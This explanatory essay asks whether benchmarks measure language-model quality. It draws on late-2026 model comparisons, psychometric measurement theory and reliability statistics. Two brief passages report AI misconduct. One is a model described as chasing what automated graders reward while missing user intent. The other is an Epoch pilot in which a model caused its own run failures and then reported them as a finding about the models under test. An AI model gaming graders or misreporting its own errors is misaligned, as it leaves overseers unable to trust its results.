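# Can benchmarks measure how good a language model is?

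## What is being asked, and what a benchmark is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, including computer code, in reply to instructions. The companies that build these models and the people who choose between them compare them mostly by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, which gives each model a number. Many people who use the models daily think these numbers leave something out, and some think no number could measure it.

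In November 2026 OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored higher on a benchmark than Google DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Neon, but users preferred Neon. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs the benchmark, GDPx, which has 206 tasks from eleven fields such as chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported on November 26 that Astra ranked first with 19.3% and Neon sixth with 10.1%. They noted that users on the social network X were panning Astra and praising Neon, which some declared the best model in the world. Kan and colleagues sided with the benchmark. They argued that most of those users do not set problems hard enough to push the best models to their limits, so their impressions reflect how agreeable a model is to work with. Kan and colleagues built GDPx and have a stake in it, but they conceded that they too find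 OpenAI's new models "extremely unpleasant to work with".

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described the same split and explained it differently. Astra leads GDPx and ties for the top of a broad index of benchmarks, yet most of the feedback he collected was negative. He says the model solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing whatever an automated grader will reward, but often fails to work out what the user wanted. If that is right, users are complaining about more than the model's manners, because working out what someone wants is part of most jobs. A benchmark task that states its goal hardly tests this ability.

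Posts on X are a poor sample of users. Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for one, provides a better sample. In the week of November 16 to 22, Neon ranked third there with 1513 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh with 1503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The order is reversed on the firm Artificial Analysis's composite of several benchmarks, where Neon placed third, behind Astra and Fable (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). But Arena's points follow the Elo system from chess, so Neon's ten-point lead means it would win only about 51 of 100 contests against Fable, and the difference may be noise.

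### From one prompt to one score

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of programming, has 500 items, which is the testers' term for individual questions or tasks. Each item pairs a real bug report from an open-source project with the project's code from before the bug was fixed. Suppose the report is that Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepts usernames that end in an invisible line break. The model receives the report and an instruction to fix the code. It works inside a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and computation limit that the testers run it with. The model uses the harness to open files, edit them and run the program, until it stops or reaches the limit. The harness then runs a set of checks that the model has not seen. Some test whether Django now rejects such usernames, and others test whether everything else still works. The item scores 1 if all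 the checks pass and 0 otherwise.

The aggregate score is the share of items scored 1. Digital Applied (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, led the table in June 2026 with 95.0%, or 475 of 500 items. A one-line repair and a tangled fifty-line repair both earn a 1 if they pass the checks, and the score doesn't show whether the project's maintainers could read either.

Every part of this setup involves a choice, and a different choice can change the ranking. SemiAnalysis picked the fields where it expects AI to matter most and left out government and real estate. It gives no credit for partly correct answers in law and finance. When Kan and colleagues allowed partial credit and dropped the three fields where safety filters sometimes make a model refuse, they got a different ranking. They thought either ranking could be defended as the correct one. A refusal makes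 a model less useful to a biologist, but it is weak evidence about how much biology the model knows.

Harnesses matter as much. On GDP.pdf, a test of visual reasoning, Artificial Analysis recorded 33.4% for Neon at its high effort setting but only 28.0% at extra-high, which uses more computation. Mowshowitz pointed out that Fable 5.2 leads the firm's composite index only at maximum effort; one setting lower, the leaders tie at 62. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The software company MindStudio noted that this run used an adapter, and that OpenAI's chart compared the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. If the adapter preserves the model's reasoning between steps, as OpenAI's products may normally do, the test resembles ordinary use, but the comparison with the older models is still unfair.

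It helps to distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do under suitable conditions, from what it did on one occasion in one harness. Psychologists call the attribute that a test's makers want to measure, such as reasoning or coding skill, a construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly. Its statistical counterpart is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity estimated from the observed scores using a mathematical model. The calculation cannot establish whether a given latent variable is the construct that the test's makers had in mind.

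### Where benchmarks stand in late 2026

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. Many tests that were hard in 2025 are now saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026 to announce the model, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Benchmark makers respond with harder tests. When SemiAnalysis released GDPx at the start of November, the best model scored 12%, and before the end of the month the best score was 19.3%. Others, including Artificial Analysis and the research institute Epoch AI, combine many benchmarks into a single index. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An index can continue to separate models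 after its original benchmarks saturate, because its makers can add harder ones, but its scores then depend on assumptions about how the old and new tests compare.

### Why mental testing is the closest precedent

Suppose someone has run 100 models on 1,000 questions and ranked them by their share of correct answers. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) ask whether those scores measure anything. People trust the height of the mercury in a thermometer as a measure of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat, but no comparable theory connects the share of correct answers with reasoning. Psychologists and educators have faced the same problem for over a century, with the same kind of data: a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. They had to define what they were measuring, find items that were unfair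 to some test-takers, compare people who had sat different tests, and estimate how much a score would change on another day. Truong and Koyejo conclude that benchmarks are tests in the psychologist's sense and that the same methods apply. Fauss (2025), a researcher at the American testing organisation ETS, is more cautious in *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?* He points out that engineers devised benchmarks for tools with one job, such as sorting images, where the tasks in the benchmark are the job itself. Language models have no single job, so their benchmarks have increasingly come to test general abilities. But the evidence that supports a test for people does not automatically transfer to models. For example, scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, correlate with later success at college, but a language model that does well on the SAT will not go to college. Researchers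 can therefore take questions and methods from human testing, but far fewer ready answers.

### Four claims

"The quality of a model resists measurement" can mean at least four things:

1. Present tests are poor, but people could repair them.
2. Tests can rank models, but the question "how much better?" has no answer.
3. No single attribute answers to a name such as "intelligence" or "coding skill", so there is nothing for one number to measure.
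4. The attribute is real and good judges recognise it, but no written procedure captures it.

People often treat these as the same complaint, although they call for different remedies. Better test questions would address the complaint in 1 but not the one in 3. Claims 3 and 4 cannot both be true of the same attribute, since judges cannot recognise what does not exist. It is quite possible, though, that 3 is true of intelligence and 4 of well-written code.

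Faults in existing tests are easy to find, and some can be repaired. A 2026 audit by Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly the same.

For the claim to hold, repaired tests should also pick up what users complain about. Epoch has tried to build such a test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the institute's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and applied the standards it sets for employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under test.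 Users describe this kind of blunder, and a list of written requirements was enough to expose it. Newer models did not change this result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index. These findings favour the claim, though the tasks and standards come from a single employer. If tests kept improving in this way and users' complaints did not change, that would count against the claim.

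**Order without distance.** Suppose models A, B and C solve 40, 50 and 60 of 100 items, and each solves everything the weaker ones solve. The two gaps look equal. If we add ten items that C solves and B does not, the scores become 40, 50 and 70 out of 110. The order is the same, but C's lead over B is now twice B's lead over A, although the models have not changed. If gaps in real benchmarks change like this whenever someone picks another reasonable set of items, that supports the claim that scores give the order of models but not the distance between them. Hong and colleagues similarly warn that their 65% need not mean that models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones.

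A scale whose differences support correct predictions would be evidence on the other side. Arena's points might be such a scale. If one model leads a second by 100 points, and the second leads a third by 100, the Elo formula gives each a win rate of about 64% over the next and predicts that the first will beat the third about 76% of the time. Votes can test that prediction. If it held, it would show that the points measure differences in voters' preferences, which may or may not match differences in ability.

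Model rankings can change with the subject tested, which suggests that a language model's quality is not a single attribute. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Rankings based on users' votes also differ by task. 杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Google's Gemini 4 models held the top three places for text on Arena in late November, while Fable 5.2 led the ranking for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

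However, these are small differences between close rivals, and such crossings can occur even if one common factor accounts for most of the variation among models. Evidence against the claim would be that, across many models, strong and weak, those that score high on one benchmark also score high on the others, so that one score predicts most of the rest. Even then, someone could object that the scores rise together for several separate reasons, for instance because companies with more money improve everything at once.

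**Recognisable but not definable.** The programmer Armin Ronacher let GPT-6 Astra work unsupervised for 35 hours on an experimental version of the Python language. In *Astra for Coding* (2026), he calls the model incredibly impressive but says that the project delivered nothing of value and that he does not know how to use the model for real software engineering. He suspects that its training rewards what is easy to count, such as finished tasks and short output, whereas people do not use simple, countable properties to judge whether code is readable.

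The verdict of one programmer who knew which model wrote the code cannot establish this. Better support would come from experienced programmers who judged unlabelled code separately and agreed with one another, while every written set of criteria failed to reproduce their verdicts. There might be nothing to recognise if the programmers disagreed, and the quality would be definable if a checklist matched their verdicts on code that its writers had never seen. Ronacher shows several statements crammed onto one line, bare numbers where a reader needs names, and a style foreign to the rest of the project, all of which a checklist could include. But he drew up these complaints after reading the code, and a list based on one model's faults may well miss those of the next.

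## When an attribute is a quantity, and whether mental abilities are

The attribute behind the scores determines whether a number can express how far apart two models are or only which is better. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether numbers can express how far apart people are in mental ability, and their arguments apply to models with little change.

### Scales and quantities

In 1946 the American psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which arithmetic on their numbers is meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only the order. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, runs from 1 for the softest minerals to 10 for the hardest, but the difference in hardness between 9 and 10 need not equal the difference between 1 and 2. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the attribute, but the zero is arbitrary. Celsius is an interval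 scale, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out. A ratio scale also has a zero that means "none", so it makes sense to say that a 4-metre plank is twice as long as a 2-metre plank.

Stevens distinguished these types by which changes to the numbers lose no information. On an interval scale, we can multiply every number by the same positive number and add a constant, as we do to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale, we can make any change that keeps the order, so averages mean little. Suppose one model scores 1 and 4 on two ordinal tests, and another scores 2 and 2. The first has the higher average. If we relabel the 4 as 2.5, the order of the scores stays the same, but the second model now has the higher average.

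A test that can only rank things does not prove that the attribute it measures is only ordinal. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which ones scratch which, but other tests of hardness support ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, the philosopher Larroulet Philippi therefore separates complaints about a measuring procedure from complaints about the attribute. A better procedure can answer only the first kind.

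In 1901 the German mathematician Otto Hölder set out the conditions an attribute must meet to count as a quantity, which Michell restates in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997). Any two different amounts of a quantity differ by a third amount of it, which added to the smaller gives the larger. Amounts add up to the same total in any order and any grouping, and there are no gaps between them. Length visibly behaves this way. A 2-metre rod and a 3-metre rod laid end to end span 5 metres, whichever comes first. Hölder proved that if an attribute has this additive structure, any amount of it is some definite number of times any other amount. On this older view, measuring something means finding how many times a unit goes into it.

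An attribute can be a quantity even if we cannot physically add its amounts together. Temperature is a quantity, although combining two cups of water at 40 degrees does not make water at 80. The evidence for its additive structure is indirect and took a long time to collect.

### How temperature became a quantity

People could always feel that one thing was hotter than another, and early instruments, now called thermoscopes, showed the same order more reliably. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker kept a private standard, so nobody could tell what the degrees meant. The complaint appears in NYU's lecture slides on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang. Makers needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. They came to use melting ice as 0 and boiling water as 100.

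Between those points, the thermometers disagreed. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, researchers already had to know the temperature, which they could only learn by trusting some thermometer. Researchers face the same problem when they try to find out whether equal steps in a benchmark score are equal steps in ability.

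The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity in 1772 by mixing ice water and boiling water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. His scale ran from 0 at melting ice to 80 at boiling, so an equal mixture should be at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, and De Luc concluded that mercury was the best. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing water could not reveal the true middle temperature until someone settled whether this was so.

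In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed far less theory. He checked only whether thermometers of one type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass did not. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 degrees. Regnault assumed little more than that a body has only one temperature at a time. He did use a mercury thermometer for a small correction inside his air thermometer, but according to NYU's slides, mercury's error there was too small to matter.

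Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. In each round, scientists use the existing, imperfect standard to build a better one. People first trusted thermoscopes because the readings broadly agreed with how warm things felt, and later used the instruments to correct those sensations. Better thermometers then let scientists test theories of heat more precisely, and those tests helped them build better thermometers.

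Agreement between thermometers would not have been enough, though. If all air thermometers stretched the upper half of the scale in the same way, they would agree and all be wrong about which intervals are equal. Scientists also needed laws that tied temperature to other quantities, such as the pressure of a gas or the heat a body absorbs. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (Sherry, 2011) credits the chemist Joseph Black, working around 1760, with making it possible to tell a true thermometer from a thermoscope. Sherry thinks this history is a better guide than any set of axioms to whether mental attributes are quantities. Benchmark builders can check whether two coding tests agree, as Regnault did with thermometers, but they have few laws that tie a model's abilities to other quantities in the way that temperature is tied to pressure.

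### How psychology came to say it measured

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a person's performance on an intellectual task combines a general ability with an ability specific to that task. His formula for combining them treats both as quantities. Spearman also wanted results that schools and hospitals could use, and wrote that he was disappointed by how little psychology had delivered. The American Edward Thorndike, another pioneer of mental testing, summed up the new field's basic belief in 1918: "Whatever exists at all exists in some amount." By 1922, according to Thorndike's figures, three million children a year were taking some kind of mental test.

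Critics asked whether the numbers measured any quantity. In 1932, the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure the strength of sensations. In the committee's final report of 1940, the members who were not psychologists said that psychologists had not measured it, because nobody had shown that sensations can be added. The scales they criticized included Stevens's scale of loudness.

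Stevens answered in 1946 with a new definition of measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to ...". By this definition, a test that counts correct answers measures something simply because it has a scoring rule. Michell reviewed 44 psychology books from the 1950s to the 1990s and found that 39 gave a definition of this form and none gave one like the physicists'.

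### Michell's charge

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has spent decades arguing that his colleagues skipped a step. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, gives the argument its sharpest form. Psychometrics is the discipline that builds and analyses mental tests, and the argument against it has five parts:

1. Theories such as Spearman's make sense only if abilities are quantities.
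2. Whether an attribute is a quantity is a question of fact, which evidence could settle either way.
3. Evidence of order does not settle it, because an attribute can have order without being a quantity.
4. Psychometricians assumed that abilities are quantities and never seriously tested this.
5. Stevens's definition hid the omission, because it allowed them to claim measurement without raising the question.

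Michell calls a science pathological when its practitioners accept a hypothesis without testing it and then lose sight of the fact that it is untested. The word made the dispute bitter, but the argument depends mostly on its third step. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, shows what we cannot work out from order alone. Suppose we know only that four rods, P, Q, R and S, run from longest to shortest. P must be a larger multiple of S than Q is of R, since P is longer than Q and S is shorter than R. But we cannot tell whether P is a larger multiple of Q than R is of S unless we know how the lengths add up. Michell proves that exactly half of all such comparisons are of this second kind, and concludes that order is half of quantity.

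Tests can still be useful, because a score can predict who will do well in a course, or which model will close the most bug reports, without measuring a quantity. Michell claims in these papers that nobody knows whether abilities have additive structure, not that they lack it.

In later work, which Larroulet Philippi discusses, Michell goes further and argues that mental attributes are only ordinal. One traditional argument for this is that their degrees differ in kind. The French mathematician Jules Tannery made this point about warmth in the nineteenth century. If an object in your hand grows hotter, the sensation eventually turns into pain, which is not simply more warmth. Mathematical ability may be similar. A model that can prove theorems in number theory may have techniques that a weaker model lacks altogether, not just more of the same ability. Still, a number that summarised the effect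 of those techniques on success might behave additively, and finding out whether it does requires data.

### A test that order alone cannot pass

For a long time psychologists had a good excuse for not checking whether abilities have additive structure, because they could not lay abilities end to end as one can with rods. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey removed that excuse with a method called additive conjoint measurement. They proved that the order of results alone can reveal additive structure, provided that two factors jointly produce each result. For example, the volume of a gas depends on its temperature and pressure. By checking which combinations give the larger volume, one can construct scales for temperature and pressure without already having a scale for any of the three.

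For a benchmark, the two factors are the model and the type of item, and the result is the success rate. The hypothesis is that each model contributes some fixed amount and each item type some fixed amount, and that a larger sum always goes with a higher success rate. Here is an invented table for three models, a, b and c, on three types of item, x, y and z:

| | type x | type y | type z |
|---|---|---|---|
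| model a | .10 | .40 | .45 |
| model b | .35 | .50 | .70 |
| model c | .50 | .65 | .80 |

Model c beats b and b beats a on every type, and every model does worst on x and best on z. A leaderboard built on this table would look sound.

The main check in conjoint measurement is double cancellation. With (a,y) as the success rate of model a on type y, it requires that if (a,y) ≥ (b,x) and (b,z) ≥ (c,y), then (a,z) ≥ (c,x). This must hold if the contributions of model and type add. The first inequality then means that a + y ≥ b + x, and the second that b + z ≥ c + y. Adding the two gives a + y + b + z ≥ b + x + c + y, and cancelling b and y leaves a + z ≥ c + x.

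In the table, (a,y) is .40 and (b,x) is .35, so the first inequality holds. The second also holds, since (b,z) is .70 and (c,y) is .65. Model a should therefore do at least as well on type z as model c does on type x, but model a scores .45 and model c scores .50. This means the scores can't be represented as sums of one number for each model and one for each item type, even if we rescale the scores without changing their order. The table would have passed the test if model a had scored .55 on type z.

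The failed comparison is between a weak model on easy items and a strong model on hard ones. As with the rods, the order of the models and items alone doesn't determine the result. Michell recommends testing such comparisons because those that follow from order would come out right whether or not ability is a quantity.

Chance also affects real success rates. If each rate in the table came from 100 items, a gap of .05 could easily be due to chance. Each cell would need about 800 items for the gap between .45 and .50 to reach twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a difference from noise. Many benchmarks have fewer than 800 items in total. The two premises need the same check. Larger tables also have to satisfy further conditions of the same type, involving three or more inequalities, and a table that passes double cancellation can still fail those.

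### The Rasch model

Psychometricians had been dealing with chance in another way. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that give the probability of success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The simplest is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P = 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. With one more unit of ability the chance is 73%, and with two more it is 88%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the constant e, about 2.718, on easy and hard items alike, so a unit means the same thing all along the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the scale has no true zero. A scale with equal units but no true zero is called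 an interval scale.

In the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is ability minus difficulty, so one language model's lead over another in log-odds should be the same on every item. In the invented table, b's lead over a is 1.58 on type x, 0.41 on type y and 1.05 on type z. With enough data, a Rasch analysis would also show that the table doesn't fit the model.

Even if the data fit the Rasch model, they don't show that models with evenly spaced Rasch abilities are evenly spaced in ability itself. Suppose three models have Rasch abilities of 1, 2 and 3. Michell points out that one can replace each ability and each difficulty with e raised to that power and rewrite the formula in terms of ratios, and every predicted probability stays the same. The three abilities are now 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and the second gap is nearly three times the first. The statement that the original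 gaps are equal is true and useful if it means equal in log-odds of success.

### The reply, and the shape of error

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) concede part of Michell's case in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*. They agree that it applies to classical test theory, the older approach, which defines a person's true score as the average over an endless series of imaginary retests, a definition no data could contradict. They also agree that researchers often add up item scores and call the sum a measurement without arguing for it. Most benchmark scores are also sums of item scores that are called measurements without argument.

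But Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that item response theory is different. The Rasch model is the conjoint measurement model with chance added, which it needs because people make slips and lucky guesses. Researchers also test these models against data and regularly reject them. A rejection doesn't show whether the mistake was to assume a quantity, to assume that only one ability is at work, or to assume a particular shape for the curve. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that no science tests a hypothesis entirely on its own.

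They also deny that a real quantity must produce additive data. An item might tempt the cleverest people into a more elaborate answer than the one the examiner had in mind, making it easier than another item for weak test-takers but harder for strong ones. The data would then not be additive, but intelligence might still be a quantity and the item might still carry information about it. The same could be true of the invented table. But if every item type may have its own rising curve, any table that ranks the models consistently is compatible both with a quantity and with an attribute that is merely ordered, so such tables can't be evidence for or against the hypothesis that the ability is a quantity.

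Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replies that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models. When a model fails to fit, the textbooks he examined suggest many possible causes, but never that the ability might not be a quantity. Test builders also discard the items that spoil the fit, and if they discard enough, almost any model will fit. Michell himself had built a set of attitude statements with a purely ordinal structure, and the responses fitted a stricter model than Rasch's almost perfectly. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that an ability is a quantity, particularly if nobody reports how many items were discarded. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that one could use the Rasch model to test for quantity, but Michell objects that hardly anyone does.

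A stranger difficulty is that the equal intervals seem to depend on chance in the answers. If a test were improved until chance played no part, everyone whose ability reached an item's difficulty would solve it, and everyone else would fail. Psychologists call this pattern a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman, who described it in the 1940s. If a model solves items 1 and 2 but fails item 3, its ability lies somewhere between the difficulties of items 2 and 3, but the results don't show how far apart those difficulties are. The improved test therefore gives only an order, even though the imperfect one seemed to give an interval scale.

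In the Rasch model, all the information about distance comes from how gradually the chance of success falls as items get harder, and the formula for that decline is an assumption. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through haze, finds them gone when the haze clears, and so would suspect that the haze had produced them.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a perfectly sensitive pair of scales also shows only which of two objects is heavier. Physicists can still measure weight in kilograms because they can put two objects in the same pan, which gives them a source of additive structure that does not depend on error. Michell's puzzle shows that ability tests usually have no source of additive structure other than error.

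Language models allow a further reply. A model usually picks its words partly at random, and testers can run it a thousand times on the same item with no memory of earlier attempts. If it succeeds in 730 of those runs, the 73% success rate is a fact about the model under those settings rather than measurement error. Testers can't do this with a person. However, they can change the setting that controls the model's randomness. If they turn it down, the success rate on one item may move towards 0 or 1, and a scale based on gradual changes in that rate would shift too. A developer who claims that equal intervals on the scale are a property of the model's ability should show that the intervals stay equal when the setting changes.

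### Measurement as a chain, and measurement as a model

The psychologist Jana Uher (2021), in *Psychometrics Is Not Measurement*, objects at an earlier point than Michell. In physics, someone who reads "5 metres" can trace the number through documented steps to both the object's length and a shared unit. Uher argues that psychometric analysis begins only after somebody has turned answers into numbers, and that no statistical test on those numbers can link them to a quantity in the person, even if they pass double cancellation.

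Benchmarks meet part of this demand. When a model fixes a bug, anyone can trace and repeat the steps from the changed code, through the automatic checks, to the 1 in the results table. Questionnaire answers can't be traced this way, because each respondent decides privately what "strongly agree" means. But the benchmark's documented steps show only that the code passed those checks. The steps connecting that result to coding skill are as incomplete as Uher says, and there is no shared unit of coding skill.

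Other philosophers think this requires more certainty than physics ever had. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, argues that the circle that troubled the makers of thermometers is a general one. Testing a theory of mass requires a way to measure mass, and trusting that method requires some theory of mass. As Chang's history illustrates, scientists escape the circle by improving their theories and measurements together rather than by finding a starting point free of assumptions.

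The model-based view of measurement, which grew out of such studies, separates an instrument's reading from the result of the measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls readings "indications", such as the height of the mercury or the marks on an answer sheet, and calls results "outcomes", which are claims about the object. To infer an outcome from indications, scientists need a model of the whole process that covers the object, the instrument, the surroundings and the likely errors. They have reason to trust the outcome if the model fits what else they know and different instruments lead to the same value.

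By this standard, 475 bugs fixed out of 500 is an indication. A statement about coding skill is an outcome, and it needs an account of how the harness, the choice of bugs and the checks affect the count. Double cancellation becomes one useful test among several. This view requires less of psychologists than Michell does, since they don't have to prove additive structure before starting work. They still need a theory of the attribute, even if the statistical fit is good.

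Tal doubts that all psychological attributes can become measurable the way temperature did. He gives the example of well-being questionnaires. What counts as well-being is partly an ethical question and may have different answers in different settings, so more precise instruments would not settle it. The skill of adding long numbers does not have this problem, but some claims about the quality of language models do, since an answer that helps a child may not help a doctor.

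Larroulet Philippi concludes that the objections to mental quantities don't give optimists sufficient reason to give up, but that optimists now bear the burden of proof. According to Michell, they would need a theory of the test items that explains why one item requires twice as much ability as another and makes predictions that data could refute. We can imagine such a theory for narrow tasks. Suppose that a task is a chain of similar steps, that a single slip ruins the answer, and that slips happen independently. A model that completes ten-step chains 90% of the time should then complete twenty-step chains 81% of the time and thirty-step chains 73% of the time. "Twice as demanding" would mean having twice as many steps, and the model's rate of slips per step would be a quantity with a true zero. If the model completed only 60% of twenty-step chains, the theory would be wrong. It is much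 harder to say what would make one software bug twice as demanding as another.

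## How precisely a score fixes a capability

Testers can ask how much a model's score would have changed with other items, another run or another judge, whether or not the skill comes in equal units. A score is reliable to the extent that it would have stayed the same. If a thermometer in a still room reads 21 degrees, then 27, then 18, we don't need a theory of heat to know that it is unreliable.

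### True score and error

Classical test theory, which grew out of Spearman's work, treats each observed score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average over infinitely many imaginary retests, so the error averages zero by definition. The theory also assumes that the error is unrelated to the true score, so strong test-takers are no luckier than weak ones. Anything that shifts the score the same way on every retest counts as part of the true score. If the answer key contains mistakes, for example, a model loses the same points each time, so its score can be highly reliable and still understate its skill.

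Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 items, or 80%, and the items are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. The standard error is the typical distance between this score and the one the model would get on the whole pool:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score, which here gives 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. About 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way will contain the true score. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. This benchmark would need 2,000 items for plus or minus 1.75 points and about 6,100 for plus or minus 1. Few benchmark papers report such an interval.

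The same arithmetic applies to the GDPx benchmark, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 10.1%. If each of its 206 tasks counts as a pass or fail, the gap of 9.2 points has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The gap is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of tasks, and users who prefer Neon need another explanation for its low score.

The formula assumes that, for a given model, success on one item is unrelated to success on the others. But items often come in groups, such as five questions about one document, and a model that misreads the document may get all five wrong. If results within each group of five have a correlation of 0.3, then 500 items carry only as much information as 227 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 1.8 points to 2.7.

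Psychologists often express reliability as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. This share depends on the group being tested. If the true scores of a mixed group of old and new models had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 500-item test would have a reliability of about 0.98. Among a few leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its reliability would be about 0.41, and more than half of the variation in their scores would be due to chance. A test that separates strong models from weak ones very well can therefore be a poor guide to which model is strongest.

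### Two models on the same items

If another model scored 83% on a separate sample of items, its 3-point lead would have a standard error of 2.5 points. The 95% interval for that lead would run from −1.8 to 7.8 points, so it would not be clear that this model is better.

But the two models usually take the same items, so a paired comparison can match their results item by item. Suppose both solve 385 items, both fail 70, the rival alone solves 30, and the first model alone solves 15. The 455 items on which they agree don't help to tell them apart. If the models were equally good, each of the 45 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √45, or 6.7 items. The actual difference is 15 items, about 2.2 standard errors. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. The 95% interval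 for the rival's lead now runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points.

Pairing helps because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the models had succeeded and failed independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on about 151 items rather than 45. An unusually hard sample of items lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels the effect.

This calculation requires the result on each item, but many leaderboards publish only totals. It is also easy to misuse when comparing many models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still show a significant difference at the usual 5% threshold by chance.

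### Where the error comes from

In the 1960s the American psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues objected that classical test theory combines all error into a single term, although different kinds of error have different remedies. Their generalizability theory splits error by source. For a language model, the sources include the items, the run, the wording of the prompt, the harness and any judge that grades the answers. By varying each source and estimating how much it changes the scores, testers can work out where extra testing would help most.

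The model that scored 80% might always solve 350 of the items, never solve 50, and have an even chance on each of the remaining 100. If testers repeat the benchmark with the same items, only the results on those 100 can change, and the score will typically move by 5 items, or 1 point. Variances (squares of standard errors) add up when the sources of error are independent, so the full variance of 3.2 consists of 1.0 from the run and 2.2 from the choice of items. Averaging ten runs takes ten times as much computation and lowers the variance from the run to 0.1, but the standard error falls only from 1.8 points to 1.5 because the items are still the same.

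Now suppose that rewording the instructions typically moves the whole score by 2 points, which adds a variance of 4.0. With these invented figures, three ways of testing the model compare as follows:

| Design | Attempts | Variance from items | Variance from runs | Variance from wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one wording | 500 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 points |
| 2,000 items, one wording | 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 2.2 points |
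| 500 items, four wordings | 2,000 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.9 points |

The second and third designs need the same number of model responses, but using four wordings improves the estimate more than quadrupling the items. The usual standard error formula would give 0.9 points for the second design because it ignores variation between wordings.

Most benchmarks resemble the first two rows. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes writing an item as two steps, choosing a question and choosing how to phrase it. Benchmark makers choose many questions but usually write only one phrasing of each, and the same people or software write all of them. If a model handles their style badly, adding more questions in that style won't reveal the problem.

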